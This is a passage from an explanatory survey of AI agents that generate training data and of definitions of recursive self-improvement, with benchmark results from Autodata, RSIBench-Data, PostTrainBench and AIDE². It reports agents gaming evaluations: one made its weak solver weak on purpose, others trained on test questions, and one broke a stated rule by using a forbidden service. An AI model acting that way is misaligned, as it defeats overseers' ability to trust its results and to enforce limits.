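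The researchers used the loop to produce 1,300 questions from more than 10,000 papers, then trained the weak solver on them with GRPO. They trained a second copy on 1,300 questions written in a single pass. On unseen questions from the loop, the original model scored 0.37, the copy trained on single-pass questions 0.50, and the copy trained on loop questions 0.63. The loop-trained copy also led on unseen single-pass questions, 0.77 to 0.73. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, supplied the training reward and graded these tests, so the scores may partly reflect its biases.

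### Legal questions that began too hard

The first questions written from court opinions and other legal documents had the opposite fault and were too hard for the weak solver, which averaged 0.16. On many questions, at least four of its five attempts scored zero, which left GRPO little to learn from. These questions would still have passed most of the rules from the computer science test, because the gap between the solvers' scores was already 0.56.

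So Kulikov and colleagues dropped the fixed thresholds and had the judge use the pattern of scores to decide whether a question suited GRPO and to suggest changes. After about five rounds per accepted question, the weak solver's average score had risen to 0.28 and the gap between the two solvers had narrowed to 0.42. The weak solver's scores on the same question also varied more. A wide gap is therefore not a good target in itself.

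They trained the 4-billion-weight model on 2,800 of these questions and tested it on PRBench-Legal, 500 legal questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-5, which had no part in the training, graded the answers.

| Model | PRBench-Legal score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no further training | 0.280 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on questions written in one go | 0.377 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no further training | 0.404 |
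| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on questions from the loop | 0.441 |

The small model outscored one about a hundred times its size, but only on this kind of question, and the large model received no extra training on legal questions. Ordinary generated questions account for 0.097 of the small model's gain, and the loop accounts for the other 0.064. The loop's judge had access to the original solvers' PRBench scores, which helped the loop match the test. The loop's questions also became shorter, which happened to bring them closer to PRBench's format.

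The gains were much smaller in mathematics and physics. On a benchmark of 2,113 problems, the model's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1% after training on ordinary generated problems and to 51.5% after training on the loop's problems. On a separate set of the loop's problems, about 55% of the newly correct answers came from cases where the original model had reached its length limit before finishing, so the model had learned to write shorter answers as well as to reason better.

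None of these experiments compares the loop with the simpler method of writing many questions at once, testing them all on the solvers and keeping the suitable ones. It is therefore hard to tell how much the agent's revisions added beyond what selection alone would achieve.

### Inner and outer loops

Writing a question, testing it and revising it is an inner loop, whose product is training data. An outer loop improves whatever runs the inner loop. In Autodata, the outer loop rewrote the data agent's prompts, the written instructions that tell it how to work. Each iteration went as follows:

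1. The software picked one version of the prompts, strongly favouring those with high scores.
2. The data agent used it to write questions about a sample of papers.
3. A language model read the records and described the recurring failures.
4. A coding agent edited the prompts to address them.
5. The data agent ran both versions on separate validation papers. The software kept the new version only if it scored higher than the old one.

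The score was the share of questions that separated the two solvers, under slightly looser rules than before. It rose from 62.1% to 79.6% over 233 iterations, 126 of which produced a version worth keeping. The final figure is probably slightly too high, because the validation papers were also used to choose which versions to keep.

Some of the new instructions resemble those an experienced data worker might write. Questions had to depend on the particular paper instead of general knowledge of the field, and the background could describe the problem but not the paper's solution. The outer loop also removed penalties for errors from the rubrics because they were often applied wrongly and lowered the strong solver's score. Part of the 17.5-point gain came from ordinary debugging, such as fixing a formatting error in which the challenger wrote a weight as text instead of a number, which made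 the scoring fail.

Three different things got better in these experiments, and they did so separately:

| Part of the system | What changed it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The inner loop | More suitable difficulty |
| The 4-billion-weight solver | Training on the inner loop's questions | Higher test scores |
| The data agent's prompts | The outer loop | 62.1% to 79.6% of questions met the rules |
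| Kimi-K2.6, the model behind the data agent | Nothing | None |
| The outer loop's own procedure | Nothing | None |

The solver trained on questions that the agent wrote with its original, human-supplied prompts. Kulikov and colleagues don't report training a solver on questions from the improved prompts, so the higher success rate hasn't yet been linked to a better model. The improvement might not fully carry over to the solver. The researchers found that some questions relied too heavily on specific experimental numbers in a paper rather than on reasoning that applies elsewhere, and a rule requiring knowledge of the particular paper could make that worse.

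In some runs, the agent also gamed the inner loop's target by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which created the required gap. The researchers then restricted what the agent could do. They suggest that a fuller version would train the data agent's weights at the same time as the solver's.

### RSIBench-Data: whether agents learn from feedback

In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a researcher agent sees how a trained model performs, then decides how to change the dataset as a whole. Autodata's agent, by contrast, got its feedback from individual questions, and AutoDataBench evaluated new tasks without training a model on them.

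Meng and colleagues asked each of four agents to improve the same model, the base version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, on six benchmarks. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each run had 16 hours and $500 for training. The agents could choose the data and a few training settings. Everything else was fixed, including the training method (supervised fine-tuning) and the model that produced worked examples (Claude Opus 4.8).

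After every attempt, the agent received scores and records of what the trained model had done. The next attempt then started again from the same base model:

*M*(*t*) = Train(*M*(0), *D*(*t*))

Unlike in a basic curriculum loop, the software sets *M*(*t*) aside after each attempt, and only the agent's data and its knowledge of earlier results carry over. Each attempt is therefore a new first round, and improvements to the model do not accumulate across attempts. At the end, the agent submits its best version.

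| Benchmark | Base model | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (coding) | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder coding) | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |

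In 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, the submitted model beat the base model. GPT-5.6 Sol led on four benchmarks but came last on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 4.8 led. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the model Opus 4.8 submitted scored slightly below the base model. These scores come from one run per combination, and the agents chose which version to submit using the same tasks that produced the final score, so they show little about performance on new tasks.

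A later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs, the agent kept going after reaching its best score, and 18 of those runs ended with a lower score. Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't reliably turn feedback into further progress.

The percentage of searches that ended lower needs care, because a search that continues past its best score can only end below it or tie it, and ties happened five times. A later attempt beat the first in 58.33% of runs, but this figure by itself is not evidence that agents learned from feedback. If an agent learned nothing and its scores varied by luck, the first of four attempts would be the best a quarter of the time, so a later attempt would beat it in 75% of runs. The median run had 4.5 valid attempts, though the comparison is rough because agents chose when to stop.

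In one run on AIME 2026, the Sonnet 5 agent's first eight valid attempts all scored below 15%, worse than the untrained model, and the ninth reached 55%. In a run on Terminal-Bench, the same agent spent $75 reaching its best score and another $82 without improving on it. Lack of resources rarely explains such failures, since the median run used about six and a half hours and $63. More reasoning per attempt may help. At its highest reasoning setting on SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 built a larger dataset and its final score rose from 35% to 52%, though this was also a single run.

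In a separate experiment, Kimi K2.6 designed data for another copy of Kimi K2.6, with Claude Opus 4.8 again available to write examples. This is closer to a model improving itself, but the training made the copy worse. Before training on this data, the copy solved 33% of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The agent's first scored attempt reached only 8%, because its conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls from the training examples. The agent fixed the program and raised the score to 21%, but never got back to 33%.

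The agent's best attempt scored 22%. In that attempt, it trained the model for one step on a single short example, to check whether training itself was lowering the score. Such a small change should have left the score close to 33%. The shortfall may be due to chance or a fault in how the system ran the trained models, so the experiment can't show how good or bad the agent's data was. It does show how hard it is to improve a model that its developer has already trained extensively.

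### PostTrainBench: handing over the whole job

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run all of post-training, which covers everything that happens to a model after pretraining. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one high-end processor, but no starting code or data. The test combines four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with seven benchmarks, and the overall score is a weighted average.

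In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a base model to write Python functions. It assembled 203,178 training examples, but training timed out after nearly six hours, only 38% complete. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and used its remaining time for a last run with 30,000 examples. The base model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37.3%.

The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The agents' gain is smaller than it appears, because base models can often solve a problem but give the answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, the base models reached 18.1% without further training. They expect agents to reach about 30% by teaching format and instruction-following,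 with harder work needed after that.

Agents beat the official models on a few narrow targets. One raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model must request a software tool in exactly the right form, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was training a general assistant, and the agent could spend all ten hours on one skill. The agents also used conventional methods. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only those using Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

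Scores rose quickly between model generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, scored 28.6%. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

Some agents gamed the test by training on its questions or close copies of them. One submitted an existing instruction-tuned model instead of its own work, and another used a paid service to generate data, hours after noting that the rules forbade it. A language model reviewed each run for contaminated data and substituted models, and flagged runs received the base model's score. Opus 4.6 performed best but was also flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. An agent that controls the training data can easily raise a score without improving the model, and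 a checker may miss the subtler cases.

### How much human-written procedure helps

Agents on PostTrainBench have to work out on their own how to organise a training project. Two groups tested what happens when people give them some of that knowledge.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote procedures for an agent to follow when preparing data, training and evaluating models, planning, and keeping records. The agent must check how the benchmark scores answers before it chooses a data format, and it must try a small training run before a large one. After each evaluation, it must classify the main failures as problems with the data, the training or the way the model runs. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9% and that of the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6%. GPT-5.4's gain is modest, given that Rank and colleagues had measured it at 20.2% without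 such help.

Removing one set of procedures at a time shows where they helped, at least for GPT-5.4 working on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No procedures | 26.7% |
| All procedures | 32.6% |
| Without data procedures | 29.1% |
| Without planning and record-keeping | 24.1% |
| Without evaluation procedures | 24.0% |
| Without training procedures | 20.2% |

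The data procedures mattered least. Three of the partial versions did worse than no procedures, so either incomplete guidance hinders agents or the scores vary a lot between runs. Still, the results suggest that mishandling files, training runs and test results can hurt an agent's score more than choosing poor data. RSIBench-Data is designed to remove most of those difficulties, so it tests data research better but covers less of the whole job.

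Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built ANDES, a tool that writes training examples on request. An agent specifies the ability it wants to teach and the number of examples it needs. ANDES selects from a tree of 1,182 scenarios, such as preventing information leaks, and uses language models to write questions and answers set in them. It adds new scenarios as it uses up the old ones. It also criticises and rewrites the answers, then reports how repetitive the batch is so that the agent can adjust its next request.

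Zhao, Ye and colleagues tested ANDES with GLM-4.7. With a standard set of agent tools, GLM-4.7 scored 7.5%, the same as the untrained base models. Tools built for running training jobs raised its score to 21.6%, and adding ANDES raised it to 33.4%, ahead of Opus 4.7's 28.6%. For one base model, removing the feedback reports lowered the score from 30.4% to 26.8%, so most of ANDES's benefit there came from the ready-made data generator and a smaller part from the feedback.

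A weaker agent with good tools can therefore outperform a stronger one without them. The comparison with Opus 4.7 may not be entirely fair, because ANDES uses language models to write its data, while the original PostTrainBench rules barred agents from using their OpenAI access, which they had for grading, to write training data. The 33.4% score is also well below the official models' 51.1%.

People designed both the procedures in AutoTrainess and the generator in ANDES, so the higher scores reflect human expertise as well as the agent's. Autodata's outer loop found some comparable rules without human designers, but its task was unusually convenient because it could score a new set of instructions without training a model.

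## What recursive self-improvement means

In Meta's Autodata experiments, the training questions, a small model and an agent's instructions all improved, while the large model doing the work stayed the same. Whether that comes close to recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. AI companies seem to use different ones, so Anthropic and OpenAI may agree on the facts even though they describe the current state differently. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet." According to the news article *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems.

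### Four definitions

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and thought this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

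Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", began with a less capable one. In the early 2000s he described a seed AI, a program that improves its own code and so becomes more capable of improving it further. Human culture lacks this feedback, because knowledge accumulates while the brain stays much the same. Yudkowsky expected programmers to do nearly all the work at first. The program could later continue alone only if each improvement revealed enough new ones to reach the next level.

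The most exact definition comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. It works as follows:

1. People give the machine a goal, such as maximising expected future reward, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code.
2. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code, together with a proof that making the rewrite now leads to more reward than leaving the code alone.
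3. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The proof also shows that rewriting now is better than searching longer for a better rewrite, because "leaving the code alone" includes that option. The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements would remain unprovable even with unlimited computing power. Later systems mostly test their rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

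In an essay for the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They distinguish this from a future in which AI does most of the development work but people still choose research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this second future is now approaching.

### Where the definitions disagree

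Schmidhuber treats the "self" as one program that rewrites its own code, while Good and Anthropic treat it as a line of machines. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) also describes a line of AI systems, in which each creates a better one. On that reading, the original system need not change.

The definitions also differ on whether people may take part. Schmidhuber wanted to remove the need for human effort. Anthropic's definition uses the word "fully", which would leave people to oversee and check the work. Yudkowsky allowed for a long period in which programmers did most of the work. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system "participates in modifying itself", keeps the changes and uses the revised system afterwards. Many existing systems meet that definition, but none is known to meet Anthropic's.

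The third dispute is about speed. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says that ordinary self-improvement produces steady gains, while the recursive kind produces exponentially growing ones. Yudkowsky thought growth might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. Anthropic's definition doesn't mention speed, so a system that built its own successor more slowly than people could would still meet it.

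The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) takes a middle position, requiring that gains increase the capacity to produce later gains. This is the most useful of these definitions because it makes feedback the defining feature and leaves autonomy and speed to be measured.

### Four notions that share one name

Arguments about recursive self-improvement often slide between four developments:

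- Getting better means that a system's performance rises. All successful training does this.
- Getting better at getting better means that the system also becomes more able to produce improvements.
- AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems.
- An intelligence explosion means that each improvement leads to larger or faster ones, until AI far exceeds human ability.

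Any of these can happen without the next. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* studies coding agents that edit their own code and finds that an agent's benchmark score doesn't always match its potential to produce better descendants, so a developer who always builds on the top scorer may be choosing the wrong agent. The paper proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants score.

Some experiments show systems becoming better at improving themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of past versions. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an explainer by the Chinese WeChat account 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the agent raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%, but only to 39.0% when researchers froze the agent that proposes the changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a more direct test on Hyperagents, a system that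 can also rewrite the routine that proposes its changes. After the system had improved itself on other tasks, researchers froze that routine and applied it to grading olympiad mathematics. It produced an improvement of 0.630, while the original routine produced none.

AI R&D automation is about whether people or AI systems do the research, so a measure of it can rise without one improvement feeding into the next. OpenAI's "RSI Index" tests whether a model can debug research systems, speed up training code and run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an introduction to the subject, points out that the index measures a model's ability to take part in AI research, not whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement.

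Even complete automation of AI R&D would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that depends on whether feedback from AI improvements can overcome diminishing returns as the easier discoveries run out.

### A model of successive gains

A short model shows where feedback turns into an explosion. Suppose each gain causes a further gain *r* times as large:

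next gain = *r* × last gain

If the first gain is 10 points and *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. They add up to 20 however long the process runs. For any *r* below 1, the total is:

total = first gain / (1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0, the total is the original 10 points, which is ordinary improvement. When *r* is 0.9, the total is 100 points. When *r* is 1, every round adds another 10 points. When *r* is 1.2, the tenth gain is about 52 points and the first ten gains add up to about 260.

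Recursion in Wen's sense therefore starts when *r* rises above 0, but an explosion needs *r* to stay above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a whole research system. A gain in AI's research ability must add enough productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, so the threshold is not a fixed level of intelligence.

When *r* is above 1, gains grow until something limits them, such as computing power or the test that decides which changes to keep. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes agents that edit their own code and stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can detect. After that, *r* is close to zero, even if better versions are possible.

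The model also covers a case between a single gain and an explosion. Suppose people contribute 10 points of progress every round and *r* is 0.5. The gain per round rises from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and eventually levels off at 20, so feedback permanently doubles the pace of progress but does not accelerate it indefinitely.

In real systems, the value of *r* changes over time, and ten points on a benchmark may be easy to gain when scores are low and nearly impossible when they are high. Growing gains don't prove that *r* is above 1, because the developer may have bought more processors. Only the part of each gain that the previous one caused counts toward *r*.

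### Three tests

These definitions and the model suggest three questions to ask about any system:

1. What does it change? It may change its answer to one problem, its own skills, or the procedure that produces its improvements. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) calls a system that learns through a fixed procedure "self-evolution" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for one that revises the procedure.
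2. Does one round's gain help produce the next? In the model, this asks whether *r* is above 0. Gains that merely accumulate are not enough. The direct check is to put the old improver back and see whether later gains shrink.
3. Does human input shrink? This means the work people must do to get each further improvement, including designing the process and judging its results.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) classifies systems by two criteria similar to the first and third questions. The second question matters most for recursion, but it is too broad on its own, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. The third question distinguishes that kind of progress from AI improving AI.

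| System | What it changes | Does one round's gain help produce the next? | Does human input shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its skill at a board game | Yes, within the game | No |
| Compiler that compiles itself | Its own machine code | Once | No |
| R-Zero | The skills of a solver and a challenger | Partly, for a few rounds | No |
| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | Not shown | Partly |
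| AI company | Models, tools, data and methods | Yes, by an unknown amount | For many tasks, but less for choosing goals |

AlphaZero partly resembles recursive self-improvement, because each gain in skill also gave it better games to learn from. But as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes, it improved within a fixed learning framework that people had designed. Skill at chess doesn't help a program design a better learning method. AlphaZero needed no help during a training run, but the next advance depended on people as much as the first had.

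A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, and many compilers can translate their own code. Suppose an engineer adds a technique that makes translated programs run 10% faster. The old compiler translates the new version, which then translates itself and becomes 10% faster too. Translating itself again changes nothing, because the technique has already been applied. The compiler has rewritten itself, but it can't invent another technique. Yudkowsky put optimising compilers at his lowest stage of self-improvement because they apply a fixed set of routines until they run out of uses for them.

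In R-Zero, a better solver changes what the challenger learns to write. The model with 4 billion weights gained 5.5, 0.3 and 0.7 points in successive rounds, then lost 2.6. This is far from a run with *r* near 1. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 argues that R-Zero changes what the model learns but not how it learns, because people designed the training algorithm and it stays fixed.

### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites another agent's code

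Weco, a startup, announced AIDE² in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, give the full account. The system leaves the underlying language models alone and changes an agent's harness, the code that controls how the agent searches for solutions and what information the model receives. Each round goes as follows:

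1. An outer agent reads earlier versions of a research agent, with their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts. It has a fixed budget for each task, so it can't win by spending more, and it sees only public scores.
3. The software grades its solutions on private data.
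4. The rewrite becomes the new best version only if its grade is higher.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the software accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the original tasks. In two more runs, the software accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

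A good engineer might make some of the same changes. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far, while the final one divided its effort among five styles of solution and periodically tried a new style on the leading solution. The final agent also replaced the full history in its prompts with short summaries, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. Other changes had no effect, such as a rule meant to filter out lucky scores, which never altered which solution the agent chose.

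The final version also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, in which the agents wrote fast low-level code for graphics processors. Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the speed carried over to real training runs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

But the human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, produced every rewrite in the main run, so the agent that improved was not improving itself. The gains accumulated because each rewrite started from the best version so far, but none of them improved the human-built agent. Progress didn't speed up either. The first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, and the next five were 8 to 22 steps apart. Comparing eight days with two years of human work also overstates the difference, because that work had produced the human-built agent.

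Weco proposed four levels for judging such systems, which 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes as follows:

- Level 0: AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster by hand.
- Level 1: the loop is better value than human research.
- Level 2: the improved agent is itself a better improver.
- Level 3: progress keeps accelerating on the same budget.

Level 2, which Weco calls "ignition", corresponds to the second test, and Level 3 to *r* above 1. Srikanth and colleagues looked for Level 2 by having the best version from the first 50 steps do further rewriting, then comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each did three 50-step runs from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to show that the difference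 is real.

Weco claims only Level 1. In its July announcement, quoted in Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), it added that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". Researchers in China have proposed a rival five-level scale. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes it as running from development led mostly by people to AI systems that create their own successors. That scale puts more weight on who does the work, so a system could rank high on it and still make slow progress.

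### An AI company as the system

A whole AI company passes the second test more easily than any single program in the table. Its models help write the code, run the experiments and generate the data for the next models. In one example at Google, this feedback was real but small. The coding system AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, this shortened Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

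Human input is shrinking for many tasks. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but people still decided which problems were worth working on. A company's *r* is hard to estimate, because investment, new processors and newly hired researchers also contribute to each generation of models. A company's models can improve rapidly with an *r* close to zero if it keeps raising more money.

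### What the "self" refers to

In November 2026, Eryk Salvaggio questioned whether a company can count as the "self" at all. He compares a closed recursive system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. A group of AI agents is typically many copies of one trained model, and copies working alone tend to converge on the same ideas. For improvement to continue, he writes, "something has to generate a signal, and something has to change that signal". If that comes from outside the system, it is unclear in what sense the system improves itself.

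Salvaggio supports this with an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents could build the experiments, but they didn't switch approaches when one had plainly failed. He thinks much of AI's progress in code and mathematics comes from training on problems with checkable answers, and that this progress doesn't imply models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

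The best reply is that recursive self-improvement does not require a closed system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that it can happen in a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Good's argument was also about machines designing other machines. The microphone comparison fits closed loops such as R-Zero, whose answers became less accurate over the rounds. It fits AIDE² less well, because that system received private test scores, which contained information its agents could not produce themselves.

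This answers the objection to the concept but leaves the practical problem. Weco's staff chose the tasks and the scoring rules, so if the "self" includes them, part of its self-improvement is their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this and says that any claim of recursive self-improvement should specify how much of the work people do and where. It reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI systems do much of the work of proposing, testing and carrying out successive improvements with limited human direction.

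## Whether generating training data is a step toward recursive self-improvement

Researchers disagree about whether automatically generating training data is a step toward recursive self-improvement. Luo and colleagues call it a key step, "where a model writes the data used to train its successor". Meng and colleagues call the design of training data a central part of the process. Wei and colleagues, who built DiagEvo, more cautiously describe their own line of work, self-evolution, as related to recursive self-improvement. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) argues that generating training data this way isn't self-improvement at all, because people still direct the process.

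Some of this disagreement is about the phrase "a step toward". It can mean that automated data generation is already an instance of recursive self-improvement, that it is a necessary part of it, or that it is evidence that recursive self-improvement is near. Whichever meaning is intended, the case for "yes" draws on five premises:

1. Training data is a main driver of what AI systems can do.
2. AI can produce useful training data with little human work.
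3. Better models produce better data.
4. The gains feed later rounds instead of running down.
5. AI can also take over the goals and verifiers that people still supply.

The evidence that AI can produce useful training data is much stronger than the evidence that better models produce better data, which is what would make the process recursive.

### Premise 1: training data is a main driver of progress

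Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the second category comes from better data. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that developers test. Millidge was judging from experience, and proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same amount of computing power.

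*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The total improvement can't be divided cleanly between data and recipes, because the two gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying them would give about 44-fold, but the measured improvement from using both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

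The main rival explanation is that a few changes in model design become more valuable as developers use more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to such changes. The best known is the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the experiments measured how well models predict text, which is a poor way to detect the value of data chosen to teach particular skills. They also used small models, and the researchers extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude of computing power.

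Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that both explanations matter. Its best estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with a plausible range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Data seems to better explain the most recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Even if data accounted for a large share of progress, that wouldn't settle the premise, because the 12-fold gain came from collecting and filtering text, mostly from the web, and the researchers didn't test AI-written data. They warn that developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, and they expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

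In a partial reply included in the essay, Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind an automated researcher could find by changing the data, training a model and seeing how it performs. According to the essay, many of the gains of the past two years also came from reinforcement learning, which needs a supply of tasks with verifiers. That makes training tasks look important, but there is no estimate of their share of the gains comparable to the one for pretraining. Epoch AI found too little public information about the computing used after pretraining to estimate a trend.

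Data is therefore probably a main driver of progress, but no one knows how much of that progress comes from the kind of data a curriculum loop produces.

### Premise 2: AI can produce useful data with little human work

Several experiments already support this premise. Autodata's legal questions let a small model outscore one a hundred times its size on a legal test, and agents in AutoDataBench wrote usable tasks for less than $30 each. The benefit also comes from more than the number of problems. In another Autodata experiment, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 science and mathematics problems that the agent had written, and its accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points. When they added 9,000 ordinary generated problems, the gain was only 2.7 points. The test included both kinds of problem, so it wasn't limited to the agent's style.

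The obvious objection is that people still do part of the work, which has moved from writing tasks to specifying them. Luo and colleagues deliberately gave their agents the simplest version of the job they could define. People had already chosen the subject, designed the format and decided what makes a task good. Success in one subject is also weak evidence of success in another. Qwen3.8-Max ranked first of five agents on software and terminal tasks but scored zero on office workflows, where none of its tasks were in the target difficulty range.

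Developers can reuse this design work to generate many problems. Question-begets-Question, for example, produced 6,000 training problems from five hand-designed transformations. The human work per problem can therefore become tiny, but setting up a new subject still takes substantial work. The premise holds best where good examples and reliable checks already exist, as in mathematics and code.

### Premise 3: better models produce better data

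If training makes a model better at solving problems but no better at writing them, the quality of the training data stays the same from round to round. The model can still improve, but the improvement from one round doesn't help to produce improvement in the next.

Comparing larger models with smaller ones is an indirect test, and the results for pretraining data are discouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that web text rewritten by a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model was no better for training than text rewritten by the 8-billion-weight version, and for one kind of rewriting it was consistently worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found little further benefit from using a writing model larger than about 1 billion weights. In one comparison, training on text from a 1-billion-weight model gave a benchmark score of 15.31,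 compared with 14.76 for text from a 27-billion-weight model.

Rewriting a web page takes less skill than inventing a hard problem with a correct answer, so these results may not apply to curriculum loops. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) compares mathematics problems written by models of different sizes. A student model with 8 billion weights averaged 32.8% on seven tests before training and 35.0% after training on problems from a 32-billion-weight model. The average was 37.1% with problems from a 235-billion-weight model and 36.6% with problems from a 671-billion-weight model. A stronger problem writer can therefore help, but size alone doesn't predict how much.

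#### A direct test of an improved challenger

*The Frontier Must Grow* tests the premise more directly. Its loop trains Qwen3-4B to predict what programs print. Over three rounds, each improved model wrote new programs, and the software kept those whose output the model had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. This produced 2,100 training programs. As a control, the original model alone wrote and selected another 2,100. Fresh copies of the original model were then trained on each set, so the main difference was which model had chosen the data.

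| Training data | Share of 2,340 new programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 900 programs from the original model | 12.4% |
| 900 programs from the first two rounds | 13.8% |
| 2,100 programs from the original model | 14.6% |
| 2,100 programs from all three rounds | 16.7% |

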